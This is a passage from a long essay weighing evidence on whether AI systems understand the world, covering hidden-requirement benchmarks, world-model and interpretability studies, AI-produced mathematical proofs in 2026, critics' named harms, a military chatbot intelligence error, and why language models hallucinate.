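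A model can therefore answer correctly without recognizing the hidden requirement. To account for this, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, but replacing it with a lamp removes that problem. A model that always picks the cautious option gets the couch question right and the lamp question wrong. The table shows how often models and people chose the option that the requirement calls for. It covers four of the ten models the researchers tested, as those models stood in July 2026, and the human raters who checked the questions.

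| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Gap, in points (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, and the other nine models did worse. The human score is inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. The models had most trouble when something had to be physically present, as in the car wash example. They met requirements of this kind 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. No results on these pairs appear to have been published for models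 released since July.

The models probably know that a car wash needs a car. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 questions that assume something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and that include numbers inviting a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the error 54.8 per cent of the time, and eight models managed less than 30 per cent. The researchers selected questions that had made a model fail, so these results overstate how common the problem is in everyday use. But when the researchers asked only about the underlying fact, models that had accepted an impossible plan could often state it correctly.

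Small changes in the surrounding text can also determine whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials when the prompt contained only a template for reasoning. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one and 0 of 20 with the other.

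Wu and colleagues report that short instructions restore much of the lost performance. However, their main score counts only questions with a trap, so it would also improve if a model treated every question as a trap. *The Model Says Walk* scored both questions in each pair, with and without the trap, and found that only one of 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably improved results, and only slightly.

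In most of these cases, the models fail to use knowledge they have. The distinction makes little difference to a user who follows the bad advice and walks to the car wash, but it counts against the claim that the models lack the knowledge.

Some failures look like the result of learning from text. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests of whether models can keep track of what people believe. In one, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often gave the same answer, although anyone could now see the popcorn. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when they explained in the question that people can see what is inside a transparent bag.

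Critics who stress grounding would expect the first result, because people learn the missing step by looking at things. They would find the second harder to explain, because a sentence of text supplied that step.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Kepler could predict planets' positions without knowing the law of force behind their orbits, which Newton later found. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts as well as Kepler has also learned Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum.

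They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, using some correct values as examples, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. In Newton's law, force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

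Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text is "learning a world model". If the argument is that good prediction requires understanding what produces the data, the orbit network is a counterexample. But it doesn't show that networks cannot learn laws, because it was small, had processed only coordinates, and could predict orbits without representing force, as Kepler did.

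Vafa and colleagues also tried o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contained a great deal about Newton. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, labelled only "outcome", and had to fill in the rest. The masses do not change within a solar system, so anyone who guesses that the numbers follow an inverse-square law can calculate every force from a single one. Most of their answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old, but the failure resembles the one at the car wash, in that the models had the relevant knowledge and did not apply it.

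The results for the board game Othello are less one-sided. Networks trained only on lists of moves produced legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers then trained networks further to output the whole board. Even when that board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one, so the networks seem to have tracked little more than they needed to predict a move.

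But what the networks had learned was useful for other tasks. After extra training to tell which colour had more pieces, a network that had already learned from lists of moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time. The same kind of network without that earlier training was right 75.4 per cent of the time.

### What researchers find inside

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues read the state of each square on an Othello board from the internal numbers of a network trained on Othello games. When they changed those numbers to describe a different position, the network chose moves that were legal in the new position. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark worked out the latitude and longitude of places from the numbers inside Meta's Llama 2 models.

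In 2025 Anthropic researchers also found evidence of planning when they traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it wrote a rhyming couplet. Before beginning the second line, the model activated a representation of a word that could end it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

Many of these studies use a probe, a simple program that tries to predict some fact from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the network may not be using it. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the numbers and checking whether the output changes to match.

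A "feature" is a pattern that can be present, to varying degrees, in the list of numbers that a network uses for a token. In 2024, Anthropic researchers identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) work through this example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

To check, they tested the feature on different references to the bridge. It became active for indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for text in several languages, and for pictures. It reached its highest levels only when the bridge itself was present, and was at most weakly active for similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco, which suggests that it was not a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks.

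The feature could still have accompanied mentions of the bridge without affecting anything. To test this, the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally replied that it was an AI and had none, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its beautiful orange colour. The feature therefore helps to produce what the model writes about the bridge.

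Beckmann and Queloz call this conceptual understanding, because the network has connected many different appearances of one thing and uses that connection. Some philosophers will object that a pattern can track the bridge without being about it. On Mollo and Millière's account, however, this pattern is about the bridge if training preserved it to track the bridge.

A network could also have a feature for the bridge but contain almost no other information about it. Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish two kinds of understanding that require more than this. In "state-of-the-world" understanding, the network links its concepts into facts and tracks changes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's step from Dallas to Texas is a simple example of such a link.

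In "principled" understanding, a network replaces a collection of memorised facts with a rule that generates them. Researchers have watched this happen in some small networks, which memorise their training examples, show no sign of progress for a long time, and then quite suddenly start getting new cases right, while their internal workings become simpler. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one network did a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after a maximum. Unlike the orbit network, it had found the rule behind its data. It turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations, which works for every pair of numbers.

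Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that language models understand things in general. The same model also uses memorised passages and rough shortcuts alongside the better mechanisms, so whether it understands can differ from task to task, depending on which mechanism produces the output.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for signs of the hidden requirement inside two open models as they processed questions like the car wash one. A probe detected whether the requirement applied with 94.5 per cent accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied internal numbers from a run in which the question stated the requirement outright into a run in which it did not. This multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

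The probe scores may be too high. The scenarios came from the group's earlier benchmark, in which the versions with and without the requirement differed by about ten words on average. If the new pairs were similar, the probe may have partly detected differences in wording. The copying experiment is better evidence because in Qwen3-14B it had a large effect where the requirement applied and a much smaller one where it did not. This suggests that information about the requirement can control that model's answer, while in the other model the information is present but largely unused.

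### The proofs of 2026

A system can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, so testing it on one doesn't require a trick question. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved three of the best-known unsolved problems.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the proof is weaker evidence that machines can find a new approach, but still strong evidence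 that they can carry out a very difficult one.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* has a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to *n* never differs from the total this predicts by much more than √*n*. For primes up to a million, the prediction is about 130 too high, well within the square root of a million, which is 1,000. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

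Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The permanent of a matrix looks much like its determinant, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial as matrices get larger. In "VP ≠ VNP", Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

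The results contradict the prediction that AI could never produce new theory, at least in mathematics. They also refute the idea that these systems can only repeat or recombine what people have written, because no one had written these proofs. A checker like Lean's can reject bad steps, so a system that uses one while it works may be more reliable than its guesses alone would be. But there are far too many possible steps for blind guessing to work, so something in the system had to select promising ones.

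Kempt and Lavie describe an argument by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024) that language models cannot achieve strict deduction because they work from data and have no causal theory of the world. A proof that passes Lean's checks is strict deduction throughout. Felin and Holweg could still argue that the models lack a causal theory, which mathematics does not test. A new and successful theory in physics or biology would be better evidence about that.

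Aaronson's title makes fun of "stochastic parrots", the phrase that Bender, Gebru and their colleagues used for language models in 2021. Some readers missed the joke and scolded him for belittling systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and he added a note to say so. The joke is fair to anyone who still uses the phrase for today's leading models, but less fair to the 2021 paper, which described systems that had learned only by predicting text.

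Functional understanding includes the ability to explain, and a correct proof can come from someone or something that cannot explain it. Researchers could test whether models have this ability by asking them which ideas a proof depends on, which steps would still hold if one assumption changed, and whether the method works on a related problem. Whether people can follow a proof of 17.4 million lines is a separate question.

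### Jaggedness

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review appeared in June 2026, before these proofs, but she knew that AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems. Her argument does not depend on their being bad at mathematics. It is about jaggedness, meaning that a system can succeed at hard tasks and fail at similar or easier ones. A person's skill at one task is a good guide to their skill at similar ones, but an AI system's often isn't, so an impressive result is weaker evidence of what else the system can do.

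She adds that the usual tests don't reveal this. Some test questions, or close copies, may have been in the training text. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Tests usually measure accuracy on fixed questions, so they miss failures that appear when someone rewords the questions. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One network that sorted photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions beside one.

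Mitchell thinks the cause lies in how these systems learn. People explore the world with bodies, want things and care about the results, whereas language models learn by predicting text. She concludes that whatever world models the systems have "are not like ours". The experiments on orbits and hidden requirements support that conclusion, but they don't show that a body or a stake in the outcome is what's missing. The systems' uneven abilities might instead come from training that rewards success mainly where a computer can check the answer, which would also explain why mathematics improved so quickly. If so, good ways of checking everyday advice should make their abilities more even without giving them bodies.

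The proofs weaken Mitchell's criticism of tests, because the answers could not have been in the training text, but they barely affect the rest of her case. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence that a system will notice that two drugs are dangerous together when the patient asks what a taxi to the pharmacy costs. To rely on a system for that kind of work, people need to test it on similar cases, with changed details and misleading numbers.

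### What no test could settle

Some sceptical claims about these systems have proved false. The systems have internal models of some things, can do more than rearrange their training text, and can produce new mathematics. Two optimistic claims have also proved false. A model that can define a concept can't always use it, and a network that predicts almost perfectly may not have found the law behind its data.

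The claim that models do worse where people rely on physical experience could still be true. Their trouble with the car wash, tyre and transparent bag questions fits that claim, but it could also arise because numbers in a question distract models from relevant facts they have learned. Researchers could test which explanation is right by training similar models with and without experience of seeing and handling objects, then comparing them on problems that contain no distractions.

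No such experiment can test Searle's argument. Someone who agrees with him, or who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience, can accept every line of the Riemann proof and still say that the system understood none of it. A system's failure on the car wash question is likewise no evidence for either view.

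## What dangers do the critics name, and does each depend on a lack of understanding?

Critics who agree that AI systems don't understand what they produce give different reasons for finding that dangerous. Some expect mistakes that a system with understanding would avoid. Others worry about what people read into fluent text, or object to machines making certain decisions even if they make them accurately. Many of the same critics also warn about electricity use, jobs and corporate power, but those dangers may not depend on whether the machine understands anything.

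### Mistakes in the control room

Thomas Fowler, who has worked in technology for more than fifty years, fears mistakes in systems that whole societies depend on. In *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing*, an April 2025 essay in First Things, an American journal of religion and public life, he traces AI to the philosopher David Hume. Hume thought that the senses send impressions to the mind, which then works on them as ideas. Engineers design self-driving cars on the same plan, with sensors that send data to a processor, which calculates and then controls the mechanical parts. Fowler argues that such machines only react to data, while people can deal with situations they have never met because they sense, move and think with one integrated system that puts them in direct contact with reality.

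Fowler dismisses the idea that AI will take over. He expects managers to give it more responsibility than it can handle in power grids, military decisions and the economy, "not from malicious intent, but through overconfidence". He would keep people involved in every important decision, because they can supply the contact with reality that the machine lacks.

He says this could end in disaster if the system meets a situation nobody programmed it for, a hacker breaks in, its components interact in unstable ways, or it contains an undiscovered bug. Only the unforeseen situation clearly involves a lack of understanding. Bugs and hackers also disrupt software that nobody thinks is intelligent, and they could disrupt a machine that understood electricity perfectly.

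Keeping people involved may also achieve less than Fowler hopes, because they may rely on software for their information. In August 2003 a software bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not realise that power lines were failing. The blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

Karl Stephan, a professor at Texas State University, agrees with Fowler's conclusion but not his argument for it. In First Things' *Letters—June/July 2025* (2025), Stephan objects that Fowler treats "computers cannot duplicate human minds" as an observation, when it is the point in dispute. He would start instead from an argument he traces to Aristotle and Aquinas, that the part of the mind that forms abstract concepts is not material. Fowler replied that he did not dispute this argument and had lacked the space to include it.

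Fowler's observations have dated badly. He wrote that AI "cannot advance human knowledge in any theoretical sense", and that chatbots could not reliably tell whether a number was prime. Nineteen months later, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He also compares AI enthusiasts to early telescope makers, who did not know that diffraction would limit their instruments however good the glass. But physicists can calculate the diffraction limit, and Fowler offers no comparable way to work out where AI must stop improving.

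His warning about infrastructure doesn't depend on his prediction. Managers are more likely to hand control to a system that works nearly all the time than to one that fails every day, so more reliable AI could make the overconfidence he fears more common.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks trained on masses of data lack dependable models of the world, so they make things up and handle unusual cases badly. He makes this argument in *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). He wants engineers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In May 2023, he told US senators that a government agency should review AI systems for safety before companies release them widely.

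Marcus means a lack of functional understanding, which engineers could fix. A model that writes proofs and uses the Lean checker to reject bad steps is already a combination of the general kind he recommends. But *Taming Silicon Valley* also lists political disinformation, crime and help with biological weapons among AI's dangers, and better understanding would make a system more useful for those purposes.

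### Readers who supply the meaning

Bender, Gebru and their colleagues focused more on readers in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", because people may take a fluent sentence at face value. They give the example of Israeli police who arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The police would have noticed that something was wrong if the translation had been garbled, but they had no reason to check a fluent one.

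The paper also warns that models repeat the stereotypes and abuse in their training text, and that extremists could use them to produce large amounts of propaganda cheaply. It recommends weighing the costs before building a larger model, choosing and documenting training data carefully instead of taking whatever is on the internet, and doing more research on approaches that do not need ever larger models.

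These harms depend on a lack of understanding to different degrees. A system that understood Arabic would not have mistranslated the greeting. It might still repeat stereotypes, since many people who understand a language are prejudiced. An extremist would presumably get better propaganda from a system that understood the intended audience.

The Vatican has also warned about machines that pass for people. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence issued by two of its departments in January 2025, holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth. It asks developers and users never to present an AI as a person, and calls it a grave wrong to do so in order to deceive someone. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)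 who wrote ELIZA, had seen in the 1960s how readily people treated a program as a person even when no one was trying to deceive them.

In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026 (Vatican, 2026), Pope Leo XIV writes that disinformation "found a powerful amplifier" in AI, according to excerpts published by Newsday (2026). This danger does not depend on a lack of understanding. AI can amplify disinformation without understanding it, and understanding would not make it honest, since human swindlers usually understand their victims well.

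If a system really understood its users, they would be correct to believe that it did. But they could still be wrong to trust it, because they might also assume that it cared about them or had no reason to mislead them.

### Should a machine pass sentence?

Weizenbaum thought that people should keep computers away from some tasks however capable they became. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) drew a hostile review from John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had misread him. He had written that he could see no way to bound the intelligence a computer might attain in principle. He claimed that a computer would learn about the world through a different history from a human's, so its intelligence would always be "alien" to ours in some areas of human affairs.

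The book also distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is computation, which people can program, while choosing comes from judgment, which takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, include one of Weizenbaum's examples. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed scattering landmines widely instead. They worked out a different means and left aside the question of whether anyone should be doing this at all.

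McCarthy saw nothing wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while harming both the patient and the surgeon. He feared that people treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. This prediction could be false, but his more general point doesn't depend on it, because a success rate measures only what people have counted as success.

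Criminal sentencing is a good test of this argument, since courts already use software. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing among other things a high-risk score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the program's seller kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about their limits.

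COMPAS is not a language model, and nobody claims that it understands defendants. It was also not especially accurate. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that its predictions were correct about 65 per cent of the time, and that people recruited online, who saw only a short description of each defendant, did about as well.

Even a much more accurate program would not settle what the sentence should be, because judges also consider what the offender deserves, whether he is sorry and what would deter others. Prediction itself involves a choice about how errors fall on different groups. Suppose 60 per cent of the defendants a program labels "high risk" go on to reoffend, and the program gives that label to 60 per cent of all those who reoffend. In a group where half reoffend, it will wrongly label 40 per cent of those who would not have reoffended. In a group where a fifth reoffend,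 it will wrongly label only 10 per cent of them, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect. A court could use different thresholds for the two groups, but then "high risk" would mean different things for each. Somebody has to choose between these options, though calculation can show the effects of each.

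Defenders of automated sentencing can reply that a legislature could make those choices in advance and have engineers build them into the program. American federal sentencing guidelines already do something similar. They contain a table with 43 offence levels and six criminal history categories, and each cell gives a range of months in prison. The table can't understand a defendant, but people accept it, to the extent that they do, because accountable officials adopted it in public, judges have to give reasons, and defendants can appeal.

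Human judgment may also be worse than Weizenbaum suggests. In a 1974 study, fifty federal judges in and around New York read identical case files and proposed sentences. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposals ranged from three to twenty years in prison. A defendant whose sentence depends that much on the choice of judge might well prefer a program that treats like cases alike, provided he can see how it works and challenge the result.

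I think this reply succeeds for much of ordinary sentencing.

It is less convincing for unusual cases. The guidelines work partly because judges may depart from them when a case has features that the people who wrote the table did not foresee, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2005. A program would need functional understanding to notice those features, and better systems might have it.

Accuracy is a weaker answer to another part of the objection, which is that someone about to lose years of his life may have a claim to explain himself to a person who could be moved by what he says. Pope Francis made a similar point in a speech to the G7 leaders in 2024, when he discussed software that advises judges on whether to let prisoners serve their time at home. He said that people can change and surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. A judge may also fail to predict such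 a change, but can meet the prisoner and decide to take a chance on him.

Another argument concerns responsibility, which Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, separated from the question of ability in his notes *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976). He thought a computer would make a poor judge for the technical reason that judges need to share a great deal of culture with the people before them. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of that culture's writing, so the gap is probably narrower than he expected. But Kuipers also insisted that a human being must answer for anything a machine does, at least until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. *Antiqua et nova* similarly holds that only human beings are moral agents and that no machine should ever choose to kill a person.

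Understanding would not remove this objection. A foreign lawyer might understand a defendant better than the judge and still have no authority to sentence him, because authority comes from a public appointment and from having to answer for the result. The objection therefore rules out a program that makes the final decision with nobody answerable for it, but not one that advises a judge. However, a judge who signs every recommendation without being able to check it is only formally accountable.

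### Harms that do not depend on understanding

Bender's recent work combines doubts about the technology with complaints that do not depend on them. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. She says it was a marketing term from the start, when McCarthy and three colleagues used it to win funding for a 1956 summer project. Today people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text. She argues that using one name for them all creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly, when they are separate systems built for particular purposes.

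That description fits chess engines and face-matching programs. It fits language models less well, because a single model can translate, write code, interpret photographs and work on proofs. Bender is still right that success in one of these technologies is no evidence about another, so one program's skill at predicting proteins is no reason for a hospital to buy a chatbot.

The harms Bender asks regulators to address are more concrete. KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), a Seattle television report from November, quotes her on damage to the environment, labour, education and healthcare. She wants policy to start from the people affected, such as those who live near data centres or have lost their jobs. In August, she called for "firm 'AI' resistance" instead of an "uncomfortable middle ground" (Bender, 2026).

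Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, is more concerned with who controls the technology. In a November interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she said "magical machine gods don't exist". She thinks wealthy backers of AI who promise utopia and warn of extinction are really saying that they should be in charge. Whether talk of extinction draws attention from other harms is a separate dispute. In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres recommended that researchers stop trying to build one system that does everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

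Her worry about power does not depend on the claim that machine gods are impossible. If AI is mostly hype, a few companies still gain money, land and political influence from it. If they do build something far more capable than people, they will gain much more power. Pope Leo makes the same complaint, which also does not depend on whether such machines are possible. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and turns people into data points.

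The concern about energy use depends almost as little on whether AI systems understand anything, since a data centre draws the same current either way. But people usually want to know whether the electricity is worth it, and that depends on what the model produces. Someone who thinks the output is worthless will consider all the electricity wasted, while someone who expects new medicines will accept a good deal of electricity use. In either case, a family whose bills rise because of a nearby data centre may see the benefits go to other people.

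The table asks what would happen to each claim if the system had functional understanding.

| Claimed harm | How the claim uses the premise | Would it survive if the system understood? |
|---|---|---|
| AI running a power grid mishandles an unforeseen situation | Understanding would prevent the error | Mostly not, though experts make mistakes too |
| A hacker or a bug disrupts the grid | It doesn't need it | Yes |
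| Police act on a fluent mistranslation | Understanding would prevent the error, and fluency hides it | Mostly not |
| A model repeats stereotypes | Understanding might help | Partly, since people who understand can be prejudiced |
| Users trust a chatbot because they think it understands them | They credit it with something it lacks | Partly, since it might understand them and still not care about them |
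| Propagandists and swindlers use AI | It doesn't need it | Yes, and it would probably get worse |
| A program passes sentence | It lacks judgment and cannot answer for the result | Yes as regards responsibility, less so as regards judgment |
| Data centres use electricity and raise bills | It doesn't need it | Yes, though the benefits might be larger |
| A few companies gain too much power | It doesn't need it | Yes, and it would probably get worse |
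| Employers replace workers | It explains why the service gets worse | Yes, though customers might not suffer |

### Can an incapable machine take someone's job?

Critics who say that AI cannot do people's work also warn that it will cause unemployment. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) complains that the political left has persuaded itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore at the same time. If AI is as useless as the mockery suggests, it is not clear why it would threaten anyone's job.

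The critics answer that employers decide who works, and employers can be wrong or may not care. Bender told KIRO 7 that people are losing their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job". Joseph Cosgrove of Providence College similarly argues in First Things' *Letters—December 2025* (2025) that the threat comes from imagining we can subcontract work that needs real intelligence to "a dumb machine".

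An employer does not even have to be mistaken. Let *w* be the cost of employing a worker, *c* the cost of the machine, *L* the total damage from its worse work, and *b* the share of that damage that falls on the employer. Replacing the worker pays whenever

*w* − *c* > *bL*.

Suppose the worker costs $50,000 a year, the machine costs $5,000, and the machine's mistakes do $100,000 of damage, a fifth of which falls on the employer. The employer saves $45,000 and loses $20,000, a net gain of $25,000, while customers and others lose $80,000. Such an outcome is most likely where customers cannot judge the quality of the work or cannot go elsewhere, as with many public services.

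Something similar happened in 2023 at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. Soon after its helpline staff voted to unionize, the charity announced that it would close the helpline and direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. It took Tessa offline within weeks, after users reported that the chatbot had given them weight-loss advice.

So critics can consistently say that a machine does a job badly and will still replace the people who do it. But this answer only explains how a poor machine could replace people, and isn't evidence that today's machines are poor. If a programmer loses her job to one of the models that did so well in METR's coding tests, the model may do much of the work as well as she did, and her employer will then have less reason to rehire her.

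The two cases call for different remedies. If the machine does the job worse than the worker, the law can make employers pay for more of the damage it causes, which raises *b* and protects both workers and customers. If the machine does the job as well, it causes little damage, so that rule does not help the worker. She would need bargaining power, retraining or a share of the savings, and critics who tell her that the machine cannot really do her job give her little reason to ask for them.

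## How much harm comes from trusting confident mistakes?

In spring 2026, during the United States' war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to board it. The report was false, and its central claim came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, disclosed the episode for CNN in September. It resembles Fowler's warning about overconfident managers giving AI too much responsibility, except that nobody had decided to let AI choose which ships to board.

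### From a chatbot to aircraft in the air

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board.

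Officials then looked at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. In the opinion of one of its sources, the episode "almost started a war", but boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would have been serious even without a war.

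The chatbot made the false identification, but it isn't clear whether it filled a gap with a guess, misread the manifest or drew a bad inference from conflicting data. People were responsible for the later failures. The analyst passed on a claim that could send armed men onto a foreign ship, apparently without checking it against the intelligence it was supposed to come from. Formatting the claim with AI added no information, but it made a chatbot's answer look like an analyst's assessment.

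The argument that people trust AI because it seems to understand may apply to the analyst, but it doesn't apply to the commanders, who apparently did not know that a chatbot had supplied the claim. They trusted a familiar report format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. A warning about the limits of chatbots would not have helped them unless they had also known that the report relied on one.

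Intelligence agencies made mistakes like this before they had chatbots. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an inquiry into a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in February 2026. The military was using AI to select targets on a large scale, but investigators found two main failures: people missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and computer systems did not share information.

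AI does make it easier to produce many such mistakes. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 aims to give leading models to three million military and civilian staff. CNN's sources said different organisations follow different safety procedures and that similar errors had happened before. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and look for other serious failures the public has not heard about, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

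### Why models guess

Chatbots often present guesses as facts, even when users ask them not to. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Part of the explanation lies in the early stage of training, when the network learns to predict text. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random errors and uses the probabilities that the network gives them to sort one from the other. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from some correction terms that are usually small,

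error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

A network that can't tell true statements from false ones will write false ones. Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the network should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This estimate uses a method that Alan Turing devised for working out how much a sample has missed. Similarly, if many of the species in a birdwatcher's notebook appear only once, there are probably many others she hasn't seen.

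The proof makes no assumption about whether the network understands anything. An earlier version of the theory didn't even use the ordinary idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that that version counted a statement as a fact if it belonged to the body of documents the training text came from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a correct theorem that isn't in Wikipedia.

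Kalai and colleagues argue that errors of this kind are inevitable only for "base models", which have been trained only to predict text. They describe a program that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program understands about as much as Block's lookup table, so a lack of understanding can't be enough to make a system hallucinate.

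Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

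The incentive changes if wrong answers lose marks. Let the penalty be *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

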